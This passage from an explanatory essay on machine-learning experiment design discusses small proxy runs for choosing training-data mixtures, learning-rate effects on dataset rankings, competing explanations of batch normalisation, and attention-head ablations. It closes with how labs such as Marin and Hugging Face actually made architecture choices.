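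Real sources can behave like the last column. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (Mao and Du, 2026) fitted a formula of this kind to the 512 small models of *RegMix* (2024), each trained on a different mixture of 17 sources. Scientific preprints, GitHub code and court opinions looked weak by their own coefficients, but each had a strong favourable interaction with web text. The interaction coefficient for preprints was −2.62, so the fitted loss for an even split of preprints and web text is 0.66 below the average of the fitted losses for each source alone.

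The single-source coefficients are less trustworthy. The best one, for a collection of company emails from Enron, is an estimate for a model trained only on those emails. The Enron share rounds to zero in eight consecutive mixtures from *RegMix*'s list, so the estimate extrapolates very far from those mixtures.

Repetition complicates the substitution further, because large runs use up a source and repeat it, while small runs rarely do. Beam, an open-weight model from the company Reflection AI, was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 8.4 trillion of these were code, drawn from 3.6 trillion different tokens that were each used 2.3 times on average. A test run a hundredth as long needs only 84 billion tokens of code, which could all be fresh text, and this would make extra code look better than it will be in the full run. Reflection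 AI therefore shrinks each source in proportion to the run, so that the test uses 36 billion different tokens of code 2.3 times each on average.

### Comparing whole datasets

The simplest way to choose training data is to train the same small model on each candidate dataset and pick the dataset that gives the best score. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how often this choice is right by also training larger models on every candidate, including the ones that lost. They used 25 datasets, including popular web collections, the same collections under different quality filters, and versions of one collection without code or without Reddit. On each dataset they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with 100 tokens per parameter and three random seeds. They then measured the share of the 300 possible pairs of datasets in which a small model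 picked the one that won at 1 billion parameters.

Models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two datasets would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model about 80 percent of the time, and each took roughly 2 percent of the larger model's computation. That is much better than guessing, but they still put about 60 pairs in the wrong order. The measure counts a near-tie the same as a wide gap, and the large models' scores also vary between seeds, with a standard deviation of up to 2 points for some datasets. So a developer who trusts the small runs will probably choose a much worse dataset less than a fifth of the time.

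Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting curves across several model sizes and extrapolating to the largest. None led to better decisions than ranking at a single size with the same amount of computation. This is surprising, because a ranking at one size can't show whether two curves will cross later. They attribute the result to fairly few crossings mattering, though they add that the measured curves often cross and that noise is hard to tell from a true crossing. Errors in the fitted curves may also cancel out the benefit of extrapolating.

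The computation needed for a reliable ranking depends on the benchmark. ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, gave consistent rankings with a hundred-thousandth of the target computation. Rankings from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, were hardly better than guesses until the experiments used nearly as much computation as the full run.

### Half old, half new

For Beam's mid-training, Reflection AI had many small datasets to judge and tested them one at a time:

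1. It took the stable mixture from the previous large run.
2. It trained a smaller model, for a shorter time, on half that mixture and half the new source.
3. It looked at benchmark results for gains, and for damage to abilities the source was not meant to affect.
4. It traced sudden jumps in the loss to the batches that caused them, and wrote filters for the corrupted or repetitive text it found there.

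Every candidate replaces the same text in the same proportion, so the candidates can be compared with one another. Giving each one half the budget also makes its effect easier to distinguish from noise. But no small dataset will get half of the final mixture, and the best share may be much lower. For example, if giving a new source a share p changes the loss by −0.2p + 0.5p², the source raises the loss by 0.025 at 50 percent and fails the test, though it would have lowered the loss by 0.02 at 20 percent. The test also combines each source only with the old mixture, so two new sources that add the same information can both pass.

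The company required more evidence before changing the mixture for the main training run. It tested such changes on a series of models with about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, and found little signal below 500 million. It fitted a curve to the baseline's losses and used it to calculate each change's compute-equivalent gain. It treated gains of 5 percent or less as noise, and required larger gains to appear reliably across model sizes.

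One of these tests shows why testing at several model sizes is worth the expense. Reflection AI had sorted its English web text into twenty quality tiers and tested how many to keep. Keeping fewer means better text but more repetition. The best number was three at the smallest size and six at the largest, so a developer who tested only the smallest model would have thrown away text that the larger ones could use. The company kept nine because the final run was much longer than any of the tests. That is a sensible reading of the trend, but nine was not the best number in any of the tests.

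*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) also found that the best mixture of sources changes with model size. It used a formula fitted only to small runs to predict the best mixture for a model with 700 million parameters. At that size, the predicted mixture beat the one that was best for 200 million. The change may not matter much when the increase in size is small. In *MergeMix* (2026), a mid-training mixture chosen with an 8-billion-parameter model still beat a hand-tuned one at 16 billion.

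### Fitting a regression to many small mixtures

With twenty or more sources there are far too many mixtures to compare one by one. Regression methods train small models on a sample of mixtures and predict the others. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe the version that the Allen Institute for AI used for its Olmo 3 models. For m sources, it works as follows:

1. Draw at least 3(m + 1) random mixtures and train a model with 30 million parameters on 3 billion tokens of each. For the 24 topics into which they had divided a web dataset, this means 75 models.
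2. Measure how well each model predicts the correct answers to 52 tasks, in bits per byte.
3. For each task i, fit fᵢ(p) = cᵢ + exp(Aᵢ · p), where p is the list of shares, and cᵢ and Aᵢ are the fitted numbers.
4. Find the mixture with the lowest average prediction, subject to a cap on how often the run may repeat any source and a penalty for departing from the natural proportions of the available text.
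5. Train the large model on that mixture.

The 75 small models together take about 7 percent of the computation of one 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens.

The 1-billion-parameter models did better with the penalty in step 4, even though it makes the predicted loss worse. A search for the lowest predicted loss tends to pick mixtures whose loss the regression underestimates, just as the best of twenty useless changes looks like an improvement. Choi, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control*, saw the same problem across a much larger jump in model size. The longer they searched with a 70-million-parameter model, the better the chosen mixture did on that model, but its results at 12 billion parameters went up and down.

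To find out how small the proxies can be, Chen and colleagues trained proxies and 1-billion-parameter models on the same mixtures and compared the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.90 for proxies with 30 million parameters and 0.73 for those with 1 million. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the proxies would rank about 86 and 77 percent of pairs, respectively, in the same order as the larger models. These figures are not directly comparable with the 80 percent in *DataDecide*, because random mixtures may differ from one another by more or by less than finished datasets do.

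*RegMix* used proxy models labelled "1M", for 1 million parameters, and Mao and Du calculate that its decision-tree regression reached a rank correlation of 0.96 on 64 mixtures at 1 billion parameters. This seems to contradict the result for the smallest proxies, but Chen and colleagues found in the public code that the "1M" model has closer to 15 million parameters, a size that also worked well in their own tests. The label excludes parameters in the vocabulary tables, which may explain the difference.

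Developers could also sample fewer mixtures by choosing them more carefully. Mao and Du calculate that about 350 well-chosen mixtures would rank candidates as well as the 512 random ones. In their design, most shares are zero, one half or one, much like the half-and-half mixtures used for Beam. They tested the design only in a simulation that assumes their fitted formula is correct, so developers would need fewer mixtures only if the formula is about right.

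### How the learning rate can reverse a ranking

Magnusson and colleagues trained all models of a given size with the same settings, regardless of the dataset. This raises the same problem as comparing optimizers with shared settings, since the best learning rate also depends on the data. A team needs to know which dataset produces the best model when each is used with its own best settings.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, show that comparing datasets at one fixed learning rate can easily give the wrong answer. They trained 125-million-parameter models on DCLM, a widely used web dataset, and on a version of it with more of the repetitive documents removed. They used two similar learning rates, both close to the best one. In averages over three seeds, DCLM had the lower validation loss and the higher average benchmark score at the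 lower rate, but the filtered version did better on both at the slightly higher rate.

A single training update shows how this can happen. With learning rate η, the update changes the validation loss by roughly

−ηa + ½η²b.

Here a measures how well the direction that lowers the training loss agrees with the direction that lowers the validation loss, and b measures how sharply the validation loss curves upward along the first direction. Suppose one dataset has a = 1.0 and b = 20, and another has a = 0.9 and b = 10. At η = 0.01, the first lowers the loss by 0.0090 and the second by 0.0085. At η = 0.04, the first lowers it by 0.024 and the second by 0.028, so the ranking reverses. As η shrinks, the term containing b shrinks faster than the term containing a, so for small enough η the ranking depends only on a.

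Wang and colleagues therefore propose training the proxy models with a learning rate between 0.000001 and 0.00001, far too low for a real run, where 0.0003 is usual. They tested this on 23 datasets that differed in their mix of sources, web collection, quality filter or removal of repetitive text. The target models had 774 million and 1 billion parameters. For each dataset, they tuned the target model's learning rate, batch size and weight decay over a grid of 72 combinations. The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

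With the usual learning rates, the proxies' ranking of datasets had a correlation below 0.75 with the ranking from the tuned 774-million-parameter models. With learning rates below 0.0001, the correlation rose above 0.92 for all three proxy designs. A team that used the usual rate and kept only a proxy's top few choices could end up with a dataset whose tuned validation loss was more than 0.25 above the best available, a large difference in practice. Changing the proxy's batch size or weight decay had little effect when the learning rate was low. The low rate also reduced the variation between seeds, and about a quarter of the way through the run, the ranking already had a correlation above 0.95 with the tuned result.

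These proxies learn very little, but Wang and colleagues argue that *a* reflects how similar the training data are to the validation data, as the network processes them, and that this similarity changes little with model size. When they summed *a* over the first 2,000 updates, the sums for small and large models had a correlation above 0.98 at low learning rates. Even at high rates, where the proxies' own losses had become nearly useless for ranking, the sums had a correlation of about 0.88 with the tuned result. They also prove that low learning rates preserve rankings in a much simpler network where only the last layer is trained.

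The evidence is good for what it covers, and it includes a controlled comparison with tuned targets, which *DataDecide* lacks. The 80 percent in *DataDecide* is the chance of predicting which dataset wins under shared settings, a slightly different question. But no target in the tuned comparison had more than 1 billion parameters, and no run read any text twice. A dataset that wins on the first pass may lose after several, and a model whose weights have barely changed from their starting values would show little sign of that. The ranking also depends heavily on the choice of validation text. A team that validates on text unlike what its users need will get a very stable ranking that doesn't reflect those needs.

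### Mathematics, code and the limits of a lower loss

Small proxy models are least reliable on mathematics and programming, because they can hardly do either. In *DataDecide*, small models' accuracy on two programming tests barely predicted which dataset would be better at 1 billion parameters. Replacing accuracy with the probability that the models assigned to the correct program raised the share of correct decisions to about 80 percent. The same change did not help on two mathematics tests. The small models correctly predicted, for over 80 percent of dataset pairs, which dataset would make the large model assign a higher probability to the correct solutions, but they could not predict which would make it solve more problems. A model can assign a high probability to a worked solution and still make a mistake at one step when it writes its own.

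In the same experiments, the total probability of all the answer options, right and wrong, predicted the winning dataset about as well as the probability of the right answer. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the total reflects whether the model has been exposed to the subject at all. If so, a dataset may do well in a small run because its text resembles the test, well before the model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Measures that penalise wrong answers predicted better in runs that used closer to the full amount of computation.

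In *Decouple Searching from Training*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also argue that tiny proxies fail on mathematics and code, but their results are more mixed. They trained 96 reference models on 50 billion tokens each, then compared how these models ranked the data mixtures with how proxies trained on far fewer tokens ranked them. The table gives the rank correlations, with the last column covering only the top quarter of mixtures.

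| Tokens per proxy | General | Code | Mathematics | Mathematics, top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.85 | −0.20 |
| 4 billion | −0.24 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| 8 billion | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| 12 billion | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The proxies did worst on general benchmarks, probably because the mixtures barely differed there. An even mixture and a hand-tuned one scored 59.0 and 58.1 on the general tests, but 9.6 and 14.2 on mathematics. Proxies easily separate mixtures with plenty of mathematics from those with little, but developers need to rank the good mixtures, which is harder. With 2 billion tokens per proxy, the correlation in the top quarter was −0.20, which for 24 mixtures is indistinguishable from zero. A high correlation over all mixtures may therefore be of little use in making the final choice.

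Li and colleagues avoid the extra compute of longer proxy runs by training one model per dataset and averaging the models' parameters, weighted by each dataset's share of the mixture. This method used 211 billion training tokens in total and ranked mixtures about as well as ordinary proxies that used 1,344 billion.

Loss has a further weakness in data ablations. Each arm trains on different text, so the training losses aren't comparable, and the developer has to compare losses on a common validation text. A dataset can then produce a lower loss just because it resembles that text. Wang and colleagues mixed high-graded and low-graded web pages from a large collection, where the grades were based on how well a simple model trained on Wikipedia could predict each page. After tuning, the mixture with the most low-graded pages, half of the total, had the lowest loss. They conclude that the grades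 are a poor guide to quality. That may be right, but the validation text came from the Pile, and Wikipedia is only a small part of the Pile. The low-graded pages may have lowered the loss because they are more like the Pile, and a lower loss on the Pile doesn't establish that the model is better at anything else.

### Reading a reason off a winning mixture

A source can get a large share of the training data because other sources are scarce, although developers often explain the share by the source's value. Chen and colleagues recalculated the best mixture under different limits on how many times a training run could repeat a source. As they relaxed the limit from two passes to none, the share of pages about software development rose and the share of literature fell. Literature had been filling space that software pages would have taken if there had been more of them. Someone who saw only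 the mixture for the two-pass limit might have thought the literature was there to improve reasoning.

Reflection AI isolated the cause more carefully when it compared classifiers, programs that grade web pages by quality. It graded the same English web text with each classifier and repeated the higher tiers on the same schedule, so only the order of the pages differed. Its own classifier had a compute-equivalent gain of 1.35 over DCLM's on web text. As a control, the company measured the loss on scientific text and code, where it expected no effect because only the English web pages had changed. A separate run that sampled the chosen tiers evenly showed how much of the gain came from the schedule.

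This is good evidence that the classifier puts pages in a more useful order. It doesn't show why the top pages help. They might contain fewer errors, cover more useful subjects, or be written more like the validation text. They might also contain the test questions. The company guards against this by removing any document that shares at least 30 percent of a test item's 13-token sequences, but a paraphrased question can pass this filter.

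## Testing the stated reason why a component works

Most ablations leave developers in the position Reflection AI was in with its classifier: they have a gain, and several explanations that all predict it. For two explanations A and B,

odds of A over B after the result = odds before × P(result | A) / P(result | B).

If the gain was 90 percent likely under both explanation A and explanation B, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the gain doesn't change the odds of A against B. Repeating the ablation with ten more seeds strengthens the claim that the component causes the gain, but not the claim about how. A result that was 90 percent likely under A and 10 percent likely under B would multiply the odds of A against B by nine.

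### How to find a test that separates explanations

A mechanism claim describes a chain: the component changes some intermediate quantity, and that change improves the result. Testing the chain takes four steps:

1. List the rival explanations, including dull ones, such as a learning rate that happens to suit the new version.
2. Find an intervention on which they disagree. It can keep the component but cancel its supposed intermediate effect, or produce that effect without the component.
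3. Choose a way to measure the intermediate quantity in every version.
4. Run the experiment, with enough seeds to tell whether the gain survives.

Experimenters often don't measure whether their intervention cancelled the supposed cause of a component's gain. If the gain survives, it is then hard to tell whether that cause is irrelevant or the intervention failed to cancel it.

### Batch normalisation and its original explanation

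Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced a layer that rescales the signals inside a network. For each unit of the network, the layer computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the unit's values x over the current batch of training examples, and replaces each value with

y = γ · (x − μ) / σ + β,

where γ and β are parameters that the network learns.

The paper's title gives the reason, "reducing internal covariate shift". Every update to the early layers changes the distribution of the values that reach the later layers, which then have to readjust. Ioffe and Szegedy called this change internal covariate shift and expected training to go faster if each layer's inputs kept a steady mean and variance.

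Their evidence for the effect was strong. An image classifier that needed 31.0 million training steps to reach 72.2 percent accuracy needed only 13.3 million with batch normalisation. (The paper's headline figure, 14 times fewer steps, comes from a version with seven further changes to the training setup, including a learning rate five times as high. The original network could not train at that rate at all.)

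The evidence for the mechanism was much weaker. Ioffe and Szegedy trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and tracked the inputs to one typical unit in its last hidden layer. The inputs drifted much less in the normalised network than in the ordinary one. But a layer that resets the mean and variance at every step will produce steadier inputs almost by definition, unless γ and β reverse this. The measurement supports the claim that normalisation steadies the inputs, but it doesn't show whether steadier inputs speed up training.

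The paper itself describes other effects that could explain why normalisation helps. Normalisation makes a layer's output independent of the overall size of its weights, which makes high learning rates safer. It also keeps units away from the flat parts of their activation functions, where gradients vanish. And because each example's values depend on the rest of the batch, it adds some randomness that may prevent overfitting. Ioffe and Szegedy reported that a version with sigmoid units, which have large flat regions, reached 69.8 percent accuracy with normalisation but never got above chance without it. They attributed this to reduced covariate shift, but avoiding the flat regions would explain it just as well.

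### Putting the covariate shift back

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, found an intervention for which the explanations imply different results. They kept batch normalisation but added random noise to its outputs. The noise had a nonzero mean and its own variance, and both changed at every training step, so each layer's input distribution kept changing. If batch normalisation works by keeping these distributions steady, the noise should have removed the benefit.

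On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the noisy network trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalisation, and both did much better than the network without normalisation. The noise had worked as intended, since the inputs to the noisy network's layers were measurably less stable than those in the network without normalisation.

However, the same amount of noise stopped the network without normalisation from training at all, so unstable inputs can do harm. Perhaps each normalisation layer removes much of the disturbance from earlier layers before it builds up. Batch normalisation would then help a network tolerate shifts rather than prevent them. The experiment is strong evidence against the original explanation, but it does not show that shifts are harmless in other networks.

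A defender of the original explanation could also reply that the mean and variance of the inputs are the wrong things to measure. Santurkar and colleagues therefore tried a definition closer to the original worry, that each layer has to adjust to changes in the layers before it. For layer i they computed the gradient G, the direction in which training would move the layer's parameters. They then updated all the earlier layers, computed the gradient again as G′, and took the size of the difference,

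shift = ‖G − G′‖.

By this measure, batch normalisation left the shift about the same or made it worse. The difference was greatest in a 25-layer network without activation functions. The version without batch normalisation had almost no shift. In the normalised version, G and G′ were nearly uncorrelated, yet it trained far better.

"How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?" tested variants that divide by other measures of size, such as the average absolute value, instead of the standard deviation. These variants performed about as well as batch normalisation, although the input distributions shifted more than in a network with no normalisation.

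### Smoothness as a replacement explanation

Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalisation works by making the loss smoother. A loss is smooth if its gradient changes slowly as the parameters move. Formally, it is β-smooth if the gradients at any two points differ by at most β times the distance between the points (this β is unrelated to the one in the normalisation layer). When β is small, the gradient remains a good guide over a long step, so a developer can use a higher learning rate.

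*How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* tests whether batch normalisation makes the loss smoother. The researchers stopped at points during training, moved the weights in the direction of the gradient, and recorded how much the loss and the gradient changed. Early in training, the gradient changed nearly a hundred times less in the network with batch normalisation. They also proved that, under certain conditions, adding a normalisation layer makes the loss smoother with respect to that layer's output.

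This evidence is weaker than their evidence against covariate shift. It shows that smoothness and fast training occur together in batch normalisation and the variants, but nobody ran the counterpart of the noise experiment by keeping the normalisation and making the loss rough again. Other explanations remained possible. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) points out that normalisation separates the length of a weight vector from its direction, so training can adjust each independently. Weight normalisation, which does this directly to the weights and leaves the layer's inputs alone, gives a similar speed-up.

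Later measurements made the smoothness explanation look less general. In *PyHessian*, Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019) removed batch normalisation from image classifiers of different depths and measured the curvature of the loss in the trained networks. Without normalisation, the networks with 32 and 38 layers ended up in sharper regions, as the explanation predicts, but the 20-layer network ended up in a flatter one. They also note that the 2018 proofs concern one layer at a time and ignore how the layers interact.

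A more direct challenge came from *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021). When the loss along some direction is ½λx², where λ is the curvature, one step with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηλ)x, so repeated steps make x grow without limit if λ is greater than 2/η. In practice, the largest curvature tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η and then stays there. This happened both with and without batch normalisation in experiments on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The two networks therefore reached the same curvature at each learning rate tested, so a difference in smoothness along the training path cannot explain why the one with batch normalisation still trained faster.

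The paper also reinterprets two figures from 2018. In one, β hovers around 20 in both networks, which is 2 divided by the learning rate of 0.1. The other shows a large advantage for batch normalisation in the 25-layer network, but Santurkar and colleagues had measured the change in gradient over a distance 30 times the length of a training step. The advantage disappeared when the change was measured over one actual step. The 2021 paper acknowledges that smoothness over longer distances may still explain why batch normalisation tolerates higher learning rates. However, its experiments used the whole data set for every update, and curvature behaves differently with small batches.

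Some of the theory was also wrong. Santurkar and colleagues included a lemma stating that batch normalisation places the best weights closer to the starting point. Dannemann and Junike (2025), in *Batch normalization does not improve initialization*, refute it with one unit and three data points. They start the unit at (1, 3), its best weights without normalisation. The lemma then implies that (1, 3) is also optimal with normalisation, but the gradient there is (−0.34, 0.11) instead of zero. This counterexample disproves the lemma as a general statement, but it doesn't establish the paper's title, since normalisation could still improve initialisation in most networks.

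Two recent theoretical papers reach seemingly opposite conclusions about smoothness, but both can be true because their results concern worst cases. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) proves that normalisation can reduce the sharpness of the loss by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of normalisation layers. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a deep network with batch normalisation, a tiny change to the weights or the input can have an effect that grows exponentially with depth. When Soleymani and colleagues compared the outputs for random pairs of similar inputs, the exponential growth did not appear. Neither result establishes how smooth the loss is at the weights a network passes through during training.

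Teaching material has been slow to reflect these findings. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still presents batch normalisation as a remedy for internal covariate shift. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) calls the two explanations complementary and describes smoothness as the more directly testable one. But the noise experiment directly tested the covariate shift explanation, and the results counted against it.

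The effect of batch normalisation has been beyond dispute since 2015, but its mechanism is still unsettled. Developers who adopted it in 2015 because they thought it worked by reducing internal covariate shift were no worse off for being wrong. Someone who relied on that explanation to design the next method, for example by looking for layers that reduce the shift even further, would have been misled.

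### Fine-grained experts in MiniMax-M2

Current technical reports show the same gap between effect and mechanism. M2 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small component called the router chooses which blocks, or experts, process each token. MiniMax chose "fine-grained" experts, which are smaller and more numerous. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* compares two test models, each with 17.8 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active per token, and each trained on 500 billion tokens.

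| | 32 experts, 2 per token | 128 experts, 8 per token |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 19.6 | 24.1 |
| MMLU | 39.8 | 40.2 |
| ARC Challenge | 27.4 | 27.8 |
| KorBench (reasoning) | 14.1 | 14.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 29.7 | 32.5 |

The comparison is fair in important respects because the versions match in total parameters, active parameters and training text. However, each version has only one score, with no error bar. The 4.5-point gain on MATH is large enough to be believable, but the gains of less than a point could easily be noise.

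The report cites this table to support its claim that smaller experts make routing more diverse and even out the use of experts across devices. But the table contains only benchmark scores. It doesn't record which combinations of experts the router used or how evenly it spread the tokens.

Using more, smaller experts increases the number of possible routes, from 496 ways to choose 2 experts out of 32 to about 1.4 trillion ways to choose 8 out of 128. The design guarantees this increase, just as batch normalisation guarantees steady inputs, but whether the increase produces the gain is an open question. Smaller experts also change how outputs are combined. The router gives each chosen expert a weight before adding up their outputs, so it now sets eight weights per token instead of two. The gain may come from this finer weighting rather than from the extra combinations.

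An ablation could separate these explanations. A standard expert is a sum over its internal units, so four small experts that always act together with one shared weight are equivalent to one large expert. MiniMax could therefore arrange the 128 small experts in 32 fixed groups of four and let the router choose two groups, but give each small expert its own weight. This version would have eight weights but only 496 possible combinations of experts. The extra combinations would be a poor explanation of the gain if this version scored about 24 on MATH, and a good one if it scored about 20.

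To test the explanation based on even use, the company would first have to report each expert's share of the tokens in both versions. It could then train the 32-expert model with a penalty for uneven use strong enough that its experts were used as evenly as the small ones, and see whether the score rose. Even use across devices may not affect the scores. Its main benefit is shorter training time, because no chip has to wait for an overloaded one, and a comparison at equal numbers of tokens can't measure that.

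The table is reasonable evidence for adopting fine-grained experts, and MiniMax went further in the same direction by giving M2 itself 256 experts. But the scores would have been the same even if both stated reasons were wrong.

### Gated activations and "divine benevolence"

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, reports a gain and declines to explain it. Between its attention layers, a transformer has feed-forward layers that process each token separately. The ordinary version multiplies the input x by a matrix, applies an activation function f, and multiplies by another matrix. The gated version computes a second set of values from the input and multiplies the two sets together, number by number:

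ordinary: f(xW) · W₂
gated: (f(xW) ⊗ xV) · W₂.

The extra matrix V would make the layer 50% larger, so Shazeer cut its inner width from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the parameter count and computation equal. He trained each version once in full and four times in shorter runs to measure the noise. The table gives the loss, with the standard deviation across the short runs in brackets.

| Feed-forward layer | After 65,536 steps | After 524,288 steps |
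|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ReLU | 1.997 (0.005) | 1.677 |
| Ordinary, GELU | 1.983 (0.005) | 1.679 |
| Gated, sigmoid | 1.982 (0.006) | 1.663 |
| Gated, no activation function | 1.960 (0.005) | 1.648 |
| Gated, GELU | 1.942 (0.004) | 1.633 |
| Gated, Swish (SwiGLU) | 1.944 (0.010) | 1.636 |

In the short runs, the best gated version beat the ReLU baseline by 0.055, about eleven times the baseline's standard deviation. Shazeer offers no explanation and jokingly attributes the success, "as all else, to divine benevolence". Because he doesn't claim to know why gating works, he only needs evidence that it does. That evidence is stronger than MiniMax's evidence for the effect it claims, because he measured the noise.

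His table still gives some evidence about the mechanism, because it varies the parts of the gate. Most of the benefit seems to come from multiplying two sets of values. The word "gate" suggests a switch that opens and closes, but that explanation is doubtful. A sigmoid works like such a switch, since its output runs from 0 to 1, yet the version with no activation function did better than the sigmoid version. It achieved about two thirds of the best version's gain over ReLU, in both the short runs and the full run. Changing only the activation function, from ReLU to GELU, gave no improvement in the full run.

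It is still unclear why the multiplication helps. According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), the inventors of gated units wanted to improve gradient flow, but why the later variants succeed remains poorly understood. The paper studies how gating changes the course of optimisation to find an explanation.

### Switching off parts of a trained network

All of these tests require retraining. Switching off part of a trained network can test some claims about mechanisms with much less compute. The main experiment in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) took about 200 seconds on a single Apple processor.

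The method suits claims about what a trained network does when it runs, such as MiniMax's suggestion that certain attention heads fetch information from far back in a text. It is unsuitable for claims about training. Removing batch normalisation from a finished network would break it, but that would not explain why the network had trained quickly. Likewise, a model that learned to route tokens freely among 128 experts would probably do worse if someone restricted its router to 496 combinations, regardless of what caused the original gain.

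A drop in performance can mislead even for suitable claims. Huang tested the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The model had to continue a repeated sequence. Given four words and then the first three again, the right answer is the fourth word.

The first problem is technical. Each head h computes a vector z_h, and the layer mixes the vectors from all its heads into one output,

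output = Σ z_h · W_h.

To switch off a head, the experimenter has to set z_h to zero before the mixing. Huang found an existing program that instead set a slice of the mixed output to zero. That slice contains contributions from every head in the layer, so the program removed a bit of each and left the target head mostly intact. Its importance scores for the heads had almost no correlation with the correct ones (0.057), and the two methods shared none of their top five heads.

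The second problem is that accuracy can miss the effect of removing a head. GPT-2 small gets 0 percent on simple addition, so its accuracy there can't fall. It gets 99.5 percent on the copying task, where losing a head may make the model much less confident without changing its answer. So Huang measured the log-probability of the correct answer instead.

The third problem is that the head with the largest effect out of 144 will look important even if all the differences are chance, and switching off almost any head does some damage. Huang picked the five heads with the largest effects on 100 examples and measured them again on 100 others. Switching off one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. For 1,000 random sets of five heads, the average was 0.029. Four of the chosen heads are in the first two layers,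 where damage might spread further, so Huang also drew 1,000 sets of other heads from the same layers. Their average was 0.051, and no set of either kind matched the chosen five.

These heads clearly matter for the copying task, but they may not be specialised for it, because switching them off also hurt the model's arithmetic. The difference between the effects on copying and arithmetic was larger than for random heads, but the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.078), and it was weaker still when Huang repeated the experiment with 500 examples (p = 0.274).

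Setting a head's output to zero can also do damage unrelated to the information it carried, because the later layers never received such a value in training and may process it poorly. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate the two kinds of damage by replacing a component's output with the constant that harms the model least. No constant carries information about the input, so any additional damage from using zero must come from disrupting the later layers. In GPT-2 small, on sentences where the model must identify which of two people receives an object, the best constant did only 11 percent as much damage as zero for the typical component. The component's average output did less damage than zero, but about three times as much as the best constant.

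Huang's controls reduce this problem because the random heads were also set to zero, but zeroing some heads may disrupt the model more than zeroing others. A more precise test would replace a head's output with its output on a different word sequence. If the head passes on the word to be copied, the model should become more likely to answer with the fourth word of the other sequence. We wouldn't expect a shift toward that word if the head only does something generally useful.

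## Finding out why the developers chose it

Developers may be right about how a component works and still have adopted it for a different reason. A reason justifies a choice if it is true and strong enough. It explains the choice only if, in addition, the developers would probably have chosen something else without it. If they would have adopted a component whatever its ablation showed, the ablation may justify the choice but doesn't explain it.

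Results tables rarely show which reasons influenced a design choice. Hugging Face and Marin, which both develop open models, have published more candid accounts. Marin is a Stanford-based project that trains language models in public.

### Reasons that a results table leaves out

Many designs begin as copies. For its model with 8 billion parameters, Marin used the architecture and dimensions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The design was known to work and fitted existing software, and, as the team put it, "no one ever got fired for buying IBM". For its model with 32 billion parameters, Marin used the dimensions of another open model, OLMo 2 32B, including its 64 layers. Copying is sensible because the design already reflects years of other people's tuning. But if an ablation now showed that 64 layers is a good number, it would justify the choice without explaining why Marin made it.

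Developers made other choices to fit their hardware. Marin chose 8 billion parameters because that was the size it could train for long enough on the chips it had reserved. During the 32-billion-parameter run, the team lost one of its four groups of chips and cut the batch from 8,192 sequences to 7,680, because 8,192 could not be divided evenly among the remaining three groups.

Deadlines and shortages also shaped the 8-billion-parameter run. The team first lowered the learning rate and brought in better text when it was running out of its main web dataset. It raised the learning rate again after finding it had more time, then began the final phase when time ran short. Marin says it planned none of these phases in advance, though a report that left out this history could make them look like a planned curriculum.

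Developers can rule out an option without testing it because their existing code does not support it, as happened with one form of attention for SmolLM3. Hugging Face's software also did not support mixture-of-experts models, but the more important reason SmolLM3 did not use one was that phones have limited memory.

Developers rarely cite overconfidence in a technical report as the reason for a design choice, but the Marin team later blamed "hubris" for initially leaving QK-norm out of its 32-billion-parameter model. QK-norm rescales the vectors that attention compares, which keeps them from growing too large. The team knew it was a good idea but thought it could manage without it, since its 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter trial had both been stable. After about 70,000 updates, the loss became unstable, and stricter limits on updates, a rebuilt optimizer state and a switch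 to Muon did not fix it. The team then added QK-norm, and the loss spikes disappeared. Hugging Face also left QK-norm out of SmolLM3, but mainly because other researchers had found that it harms performance on long texts.

Sometimes developers don't follow the ablation. When Hugging Face compared learning rates for SmolLM3, 0.0003 did slightly better than 0.0002. Hugging Face chose 0.0002 because the higher rate might have made a long run unstable. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports*, a public list of results, records no major improvement from a Markdown version of arXiv papers. The final phase of the 8-billion-parameter run included such a dataset anyway, at five times its natural share. Marin says it set these ratios "more or less arbitrarily".

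### SmolLM3's adoption rule

Hugging Face's rule for SmolLM3 explicitly allows practical reasons for adopting a change. A team may adopt one if tests show that it improves the abilities the team cares about, or if it brings another meaningful benefit, such as lower memory use, "without hurting performance beyond your acceptable limits".

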